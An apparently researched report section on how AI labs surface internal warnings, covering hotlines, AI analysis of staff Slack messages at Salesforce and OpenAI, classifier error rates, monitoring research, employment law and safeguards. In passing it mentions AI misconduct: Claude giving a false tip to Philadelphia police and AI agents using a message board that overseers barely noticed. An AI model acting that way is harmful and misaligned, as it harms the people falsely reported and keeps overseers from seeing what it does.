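### Silence, guesswork and inaction

Even a well-designed channel may get little use. Navex, a large hotline provider, found a median of about 1.6 reports per 100 employees in 2023. At that rate, a lab of 5,000 people would receive about 80 reports a year, mostly about ordinary workplace matters. If none concerned safety, the lab's leaders could not tell whether staff had no safety concerns or did not trust the channel.

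Managers can also sometimes guess who wrote an anonymous report. For example, six people might know about a fault, one of whom has already objected to it in a meeting. If that person is ten times as likely to complain as each of the others, a manager who guesses that they wrote the report has a 10 in 15, or 67%, chance of being right. The details that make a technical report convincing can also identify its author. A company can reduce this risk by having someone outside the team rewrite the report before anyone in the team sees it. It can also routinely check several teams at once, so that an investigation doesn't point to one person.

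Some reports will be malicious or wrong, and an anonymous accusation can hurt a colleague who can't confront the accuser. Technical claims are easier to test than claims about character, because companies can usually check their logs to see whether, say, a monitor was running. Companies shouldn't dismiss reports just because they are second-hand. Stubben and Welch found that managers confirmed second-hand reports more often than first-hand ones, perhaps because people pass on someone else's story only when they are fairly sure of it.

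The most serious objection is that leaders may read a report and do nothing. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions. SB 53 makes companies tell directors and the person who made a report what they have done about it, but they can answer that they have done nothing. That still leaves a record that the directors knew, which a court or investigator might later ask for, and people who expect to explain a decision may take more care over it. A company that wants faster results could let whoever receives an urgent report pause the work in question for a day or two while someone checks the report.

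## AI systems that read staff messages at Salesforce and OpenAI

A lab of 5,000 people might receive 80 hotline reports a year, but its staff could easily write 200,000 messages a week. Some of those messages describe problems that nobody has formally reported. Message analysis is the use of software, now usually a language model, to search, classify or summarise what employees write at work. Leaders can use it to look for problems without waiting for anyone to come forward, or to look for employees who have talked to journalists. Staff can't easily tell which their employer is doing.

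### Benioff's questions and OpenAI's search for leakers

Marc Benioff runs Salesforce, the business software company that owns Slack. In 2026 he said on the All-In podcast that he asks Slackbot, Slack's AI assistant, questions such as "What are my employees upset about?" Fast Company's *Your boss's AI may already be reading your Slack messages* quotes him saying the AI reads "all your DMs [direct messages], all your channels". A Salesforce representative later told Business Insider that he had meant public, companywide channels.

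Slack says its AI features use only messages that the person asking can already open, which supports the narrower version. Under that rule, Benioff could search public channels and his own conversations, but not a private exchange between two engineers. Salesforce likewise says Slackbot works within each user's permissions. But Entrepreneur's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff Uses AI to Monitor Employee Conversations* notes that workspace owners and administrators have long been able to access private messages, so company policy is the main thing keeping leaders out of them. The press accounts give no example of a problem that Benioff found with these tools and fixed.

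The evidence for OpenAI's use is weaker. In February 2026 The Information, citing one person familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI's security staff use a special version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the staff give it a news article about the company. The system, which can search internal documents, Slack messages and email, finds files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

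| | Salesforce | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who searches | The chief executive | Security staff |
| What they start from | A general question | A published article |
| What the software searches | Public channels, according to the company | Slack, email and documents |
| What they get | A list of topics | Possible sources of a leak |
| Who described it | Benioff himself | One unnamed person |

Access to a document is weak evidence that someone leaked it. If 400 employees could open it and nothing else is known, each has a 0.25% chance of being the leaker. Suppose the same person leaked three documents, which 400, 300 and 200 of the company's 4,500 employees could open. If access were random, only about one innocent employee would have been able to open all three. But people on the same team can usually open the same files, so dozens of innocent colleagues might have had access to all three.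 The leaker might not have had that access, and might have heard the information in conversation instead.

OpenAI runs largely on Slack. If an engineer there writes frankly about a failed test and news of the failure later reaches the press, security staff can search the engineer's messages. This gives the engineer a reason to write less next time, even if they had nothing to do with the leak.

Message analysis is common outside AI companies. Walmart, Delta, Starbucks and others have used software from Aware to analyse employees' messages, according to 2024 CNBC reporting cited by Fast Company. It is unclear whether the leaders of any frontier lab analyse messages as Benioff does. Anthropic's staff have used Claude to collect customers' problems from Slack. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that employees there build tools to keep track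 of their AI agents. By August the agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked, and even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents wrote. Agents that post in Slack also add ordinary messages faster than they add warnings, which makes the warnings harder to find.

### From a channel to a leader's screen

Software that analyzes staff messages can read only what its permissions allow. At 50 words each, 200,000 messages contain ten million words, so a system that answers questions will usually search for messages related to the question and give only those to the language model. A search for what upsets employees may therefore miss a calm post about a test result that makes no sense.

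A company that wants to find problems nobody has asked about can run every message through a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories such as "warning" and "other". The classifier usually gives each message a score, and someone at the company sets the minimum score for flagging a message.

The software can then group flagged messages by subject, so that forty complaints about one broken tool appear together. A language model summarises each group, and the summaries go to a leader, ideally with links to the original messages. Somebody has already chosen which channels to include, what counts as a warning and how long the summary can be. Staff rarely see those choices, and the leader may not know about them.

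### Nineteen warnings among two thousand flags

Suppose that 20 of the week's 200,000 messages are real warnings, and that a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other messages. It would flag 19 real warnings and about 2,000 ordinary messages, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be real. Even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real warnings, because ordinary messages outnumber warnings by about 10,000 to one.

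At a minute per message, one person would need about 34 hours a week to read all the flagged messages. There is a 62% chance that none of the first fifty would point to a real problem, so the reader might reasonably start to skim.

The company could raise the score a message needs before the software flags it. The software might then wrongly flag only 0.1% of ordinary messages, but catch only 12 of the 20 warnings. Or the company could add a second check by having a slower, more careful model reread each flagged message along with the conversation around it. The last row of the table shows the result if this check keeps 90% of the real warnings and 5% of the false alarms.

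| Method | Real warnings found, out of 20 | False alarms | Weekly reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 19 | 2,000 | 34 hours |
| One classifier with a higher threshold | 12 | 200 | 3.5 hours |
| One classifier and a second check | 17 | 100 | 2 hours |

A second check looks like by far the best option, but it works this well only if its mistakes differ from the classifier's. If both models mistake sarcasm for alarm, the check will keep most of the sarcastic messages.

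Grouping the flags lets people dismiss false alarms faster, although it doesn't make the classifier more accurate. If 300 flags are jokes about a broken coffee machine, a reader can dismiss them all at once. Suppose the 2,019 flags from the first row fall into 150 groups and each group takes two minutes to judge. The reader then needs five hours instead of 34. A busy executive might read only the ten largest groups, though. Those could include a fault that twelve people mention, but almost certainly not one that only a single person mentions.

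All these figures are valid only if somebody can recognise a real warning. OpenAI's responders investigated the alert of 27 June and let the test continue, so they might well have labelled a message about it as harmless. A classifier trained on their labels would label similar messages the same way.

### How a summary loses a lone dissenter

Suppose forty people discuss a coming launch. Thirty-nine are pleased, and one engineer mentions that a safety test never ran. If a five-sentence summary gave everyone equal space, the engineer would get an eighth of a sentence. The model might write that the team is broadly positive with some concerns. That would be accurate, but a leader reading it wouldn't learn that the test never ran.

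In *How I use AI as the co-CEO of a remote company*, one of the two chief executives of Discourse, a fully remote company, compares AI summaries to JPEG images, which give you the picture but add flaws. The executive also complains that the summaries use vague phrases such as "emerging tension". Each Monday the executive asks AI which product decisions and customers may need attention, but never decides anything from the answer alone. If the AI flags a customer as urgent, the executive opens the discussion, reads what the customer wrote and talks to the employee responsible.

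This habit protects against misleading summaries, but only of conversations that the AI has flagged. The leader could still miss the engineer's remark if nothing in the summary gave them a reason to open the thread. A leader could instead ask the AI which messages contradict the majority. The company could also send every report of a missing safety test to a person, because the number of people who mention such a problem is a poor guide to its importance. In May, for example, perhaps only one team at OpenAI had noticed the agents' message board.

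### What staff never typed

Analysing messages misses lunchtime conversations, calls that nobody transcribes and anything that staff send from their own phones. If a company analyses only public channels, it also misses the doubts that people are more likely to voice in private ones. Message analysis can't find problems that nobody has noticed, such as Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police, or problems that people solve without mentioning them, as the nurses did in Tucker and Edmondson's study.

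Messages can also show that something is wrong without showing why. Sentiment analysis estimates people's mood from their wording. Keyia Burton, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Green (*Employee listening*, 2026) that it can't show whether a team's mood fell because of workload, a manager or a reorganisation. She advises companies to ask staff directly as well. Robin Erickson of The Conference Board, a business research group, gave the example of staff turnover rising from 8% to 10%. A company can't know whether one poor manager caused the rise until it asks people whether they plan to stay, and why.

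Anna Tavis of New York University described surveys to Green as inaccurate snapshots full of noise, and expects data from workplace tools to replace much of what they do. She may be right about tracking mood from week to week, but a survey can let staff answer without giving their names, which Slack does not.

### Whether reading messages ends filtering

Benioff said on the podcast that leaders could learn things about their business from the AI that they didn't already know. Reading an engineer's own words lets a leader bypass managers who might have softened them, but the software also loses some warnings.

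Suppose staff describe 60% of problems somewhere the software can read. The classifier catches 95% of those, the second check keeps 90% of what the classifier caught, and the summary includes 80% of what is left. Leaders then learn of 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 41% of problems, about the same as if four levels of managers each passed on 80%. If the two routes failed independently, leaders who used both would learn of about 65%.

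The two routes probably wouldn't fail independently. An engineer who is afraid to tell a manager about a fault has even more reason not to post it in a channel that the manager reads. Staff may also move their candid conversations elsewhere once they know that leaders are searching. If the share of problems they describe in channels the software can read fell from 60% to 30%, the software would alert leaders to about 21% of problems on its own, and the two routes together would alert them to about 53%.

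Other people would keep posting but write with the AI system in mind. A manager might ask the team to raise complaints in person to keep them out of the chief executive's summary. A team that wants more staff might complain more. Green mentions that Amazon's workers gamed a leaderboard of AI use, and people would be tempted to game a ranking of what upsets employees too. Whoever runs the tool can also filter what reaches the chief executive, since a chief of staff who edits the weekly summary has as much influence over it as any vice president had over the old reports.

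Software has an advantage when knowledge is split between teams because it can read every message. In a company of 2,500, perhaps one employee would happen to read both of two related messages. But 200,000 messages form about 20 billion pairs, far too many for a language model to compare one by one, so the system has to discard most messages first and may discard the ones that matter. For example, a classifier that searches for warnings would probably drop both "This test picks websites at random" and "the model is allowed to submit forms", because each looks harmless alone.

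Better information also achieves little if leaders ignore it. In research by the survey company Perceptyx, cited by Green, 71% of employees said their organisation shares survey results, 59% said it makes action plans and 51% said improvements followed. Staff who see no change may decide that speaking up is futile, which Milliken and colleagues found to be one reason employees stay silent. Erickson's rule for surveys is never to ask about something the company is unwilling to change. A company can't follow that rule when software collects complaints about everything, so staff may reasonably expect action on complaints leaders never meant to invite.

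### What studies of workplace monitoring found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, a draft by Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), combined 73 samples totaling 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction*, by Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), combined 70 samples. Both report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

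| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Performance | 0.05, not statistically significant | −0.01 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02, not statistically significant | −0.10 |
| Feeling that the employer invades privacy | 0.34 | Not among the main outcomes |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting the company's resources | Not among the main outcomes | 0.09 |

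These effects are small, apart from the one on privacy, which rests on only four studies. As a rough guide, if employers monitored half of all workers and half of all workers were highly stressed, a correlation of 0.19 would mean that about 60% of the monitored workers were highly stressed, compared with about 40% of the others.

How a company monitors its staff also seems to matter. In the draft by Ravid and colleagues, people had better attitudes towards their work when the employer was open about the monitoring and when they had some control over it (both 0.24). More invasive monitoring went with worse attitudes (−0.17) and, in six studies, with worse performance (−0.22). Monitoring for safety or administrative reasons went with better task performance (0.20), while monitoring without a stated purpose showed no significant gain.

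Some studies are more favourable to monitoring. Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance*, collected data from 223 employees in China at two points in time. They linked monitoring to better performance, whether it was meant to develop staff or to prevent misconduct. One sample of this size does little to change the overall average, but it makes it hard to claim that monitoring always harms performance.

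Little of this research concerns software that reads what people write. Siegel and colleagues note that even the studies in real workplaces were concentrated in call centres, where work is highly standardised. The table also has no outcome for whether staff reported fewer problems to their leaders.

*A study on the positive and negative effects of different supervisor monitoring* cites earlier research in which monitoring by supervisors reduced knowledge sharing. SHRM's *AI surveillance in the workplace linked to employee resistance* describes Cornell University research in which people under algorithmic surveillance felt they had less autonomy, complained more, performed worse and were more inclined to quit. If monitored staff also complain more at work, a system that reads their messages to find out what upsets them may partly pick up complaints about the monitoring itself.

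Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, told CNBC that analysing messages has a chilling effect on what people say at work. That is plausible, but nobody can estimate the size of the effect from these studies. A company could look for evidence of it by counting messages, without reading them, to see whether the share sent in public channels falls after it announces message analysis.

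### Failure records, and an idea Discourse dropped

The anthropologist Julian Orr studied copier technicians who swapped stories about difficult repairs, with details that the official manuals left out. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (Li and Zhao, 2026) uses his work to explain a problem with recording failures for AI systems to learn from. A technician might happily tell colleagues over coffee about a mistake, but not if the story becomes a dated record with their name on it. A Slack message is already such a record, and message analysis makes it much easier to find.

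Li and Zhao warn that if people stop describing new kinds of problem, a system will stop finding them, and leaders may conclude that it has found them all. They call this "silence-induced false stability". Suppose a company reviews 300 incidents and finds nothing new. By Li and Zhao's formula, it could be 95% confident that the next incident has at most a ln(20)/300 ≈ 1% chance of revealing a new kind of problem. The formula assumes, among other things, that staff report incidents as freely as before. If they have started to hide the embarrassing ones, the 1% figure is unreliable. The paper presents no data on how often this happens, but the argument fits what Morrison and Milliken wrote about managers who take silence for agreement.

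After an anonymous survey produced harsh comments, including one that the two leaders "aren't real CEOs", the Discourse executive proposed using AI sentiment analysis to detect discontent among staff sooner. The team objected that this felt like surveillance. The executive agreed, and now has a firm rule against using AI to assess people. Under this rule, summarising a public discussion about a product is acceptable, but asking a model whether a colleague is resistant or secretly hostile is "automated mind-reading".

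The comment about the CEOs reached them through an anonymous survey, and few people would have posted it under their own names. Sentiment analysis might therefore have missed the comments that prompted the idea. Discourse's staff also felt able to object to their chief executive. At a company where staff are more afraid, they might not object, and the leaders could mistake their silence for consent.

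### The law on reading staff messages

American employers have wide freedom to read messages on company accounts. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts intercepting electronic messages or accessing stored ones without permission, but it makes exceptions for consent and for whoever provides the service. Many employers get consent through a policy that staff accept when they join. Since May 2022, New York has also required employers to give written notice before they monitor email or internet use, and Connecticut and Delaware have similar laws. Green notes that whether these laws apply to a tool for analysing Slack depends on what it collects.

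The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees, with or without a union, when they act together over pay or working conditions. Employers generally may not spy on such activity or punish people for it, and searching staff messages for complaints could easily pick it up. The Act doesn't cover an AI lab's supervisors. It also may not protect employees who jointly raise fears about what a model might do to the public, unless they connect those fears to their own working conditions.

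European law requires more of employers. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that analyses messages identifying people must have a legal basis for doing so, tell those people about the analysis, and use no more data than the purpose requires. Consent is rarely a good enough basis, because employees can't freely refuse their employer. In Germany, works councils, which represent staff, also have a say over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour. Britain has a similar data protection law, which covers DeepMind's London staff.

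The EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions at work since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or typing rhythm. It therefore covers software that judges mood from someone's tone of voice in a recorded meeting, but probably not software that analyses the words of Slack messages. The Act also treats AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight.

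### Safeguards and what they cost

Companies can limit message analysis in several ways, and most of the limits make it less useful for finding problems.

| Safeguard | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Search public channels only | Private conversations stay private | Leaders miss worries that people share only in private |
| Report only on groups above a minimum size | Individuals are harder to identify | The report omits a warning that only one person has given |
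| Never use the results for discipline | Staff can admit mistakes with less fear | The company may have to ignore some misconduct |
| Give staff the same search tool | Staff can check much of what leaders might find | More people can dig through a colleague's old messages |

Salesforce says it searches only public channels, a limit that staff can easily understand. But someone who posted in a public channel two years ago may have been writing for thirty colleagues, not for a chief executive with a search tool. A company could address this by excluding messages written before it announced the analysis.

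A minimum group size conflicts with finding warnings that only one person has raised. If a report covers only topics mentioned by at least ten people, it will leave out a warning from the one engineer who knows that a safety test never ran. A company can avoid the conflict by treating mood and technical faults differently. It can report mood only for large groups, or use an anonymous survey. For faults, it can link to the original posts in public channels, which staff chose to write under their own names, without analysing anyone's attitude.

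A promise not to punish people is hard to believe at a company that also searches messages for leakers. A company also can't reasonably promise to ignore threats or harassment. Li and Zhao ask whether companies should separate the records they use for learning from those they use for discipline, as American aviation does with pilots' reports of near misses. A lab could likewise have a separate team search for problems and withhold the results from security staff. It could also log every search and let someone the staff trust inspect the log, so that employees wouldn't have to take the promise on faith.

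Thousands of Salesforce employees can use the same Slackbot as Benioff. One of them said it saved asking in ten channels whether anyone knew about a customer. A tool like this could also help an engineer find out that another team has already written the same library, so staff would get something in return for having their messages searched. But an executive can usually search more messages than an engineer, because executives have access to more channels.

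Staff could also have some control over what leaders see, which was associated with better attitudes in the draft by Ravid and colleagues. For example, a company could let people tag any message they think leaders should read. If staff tagged 60 messages a week and 12 were real warnings, a leader could read all 60 in an hour without a classifier. Frightened people wouldn't use the tag, and neither would those who thought a problem too small to mention. Software could still search untagged messages in public channels for technical faults, as long as someone reads the original conversation before acting on what it finds.
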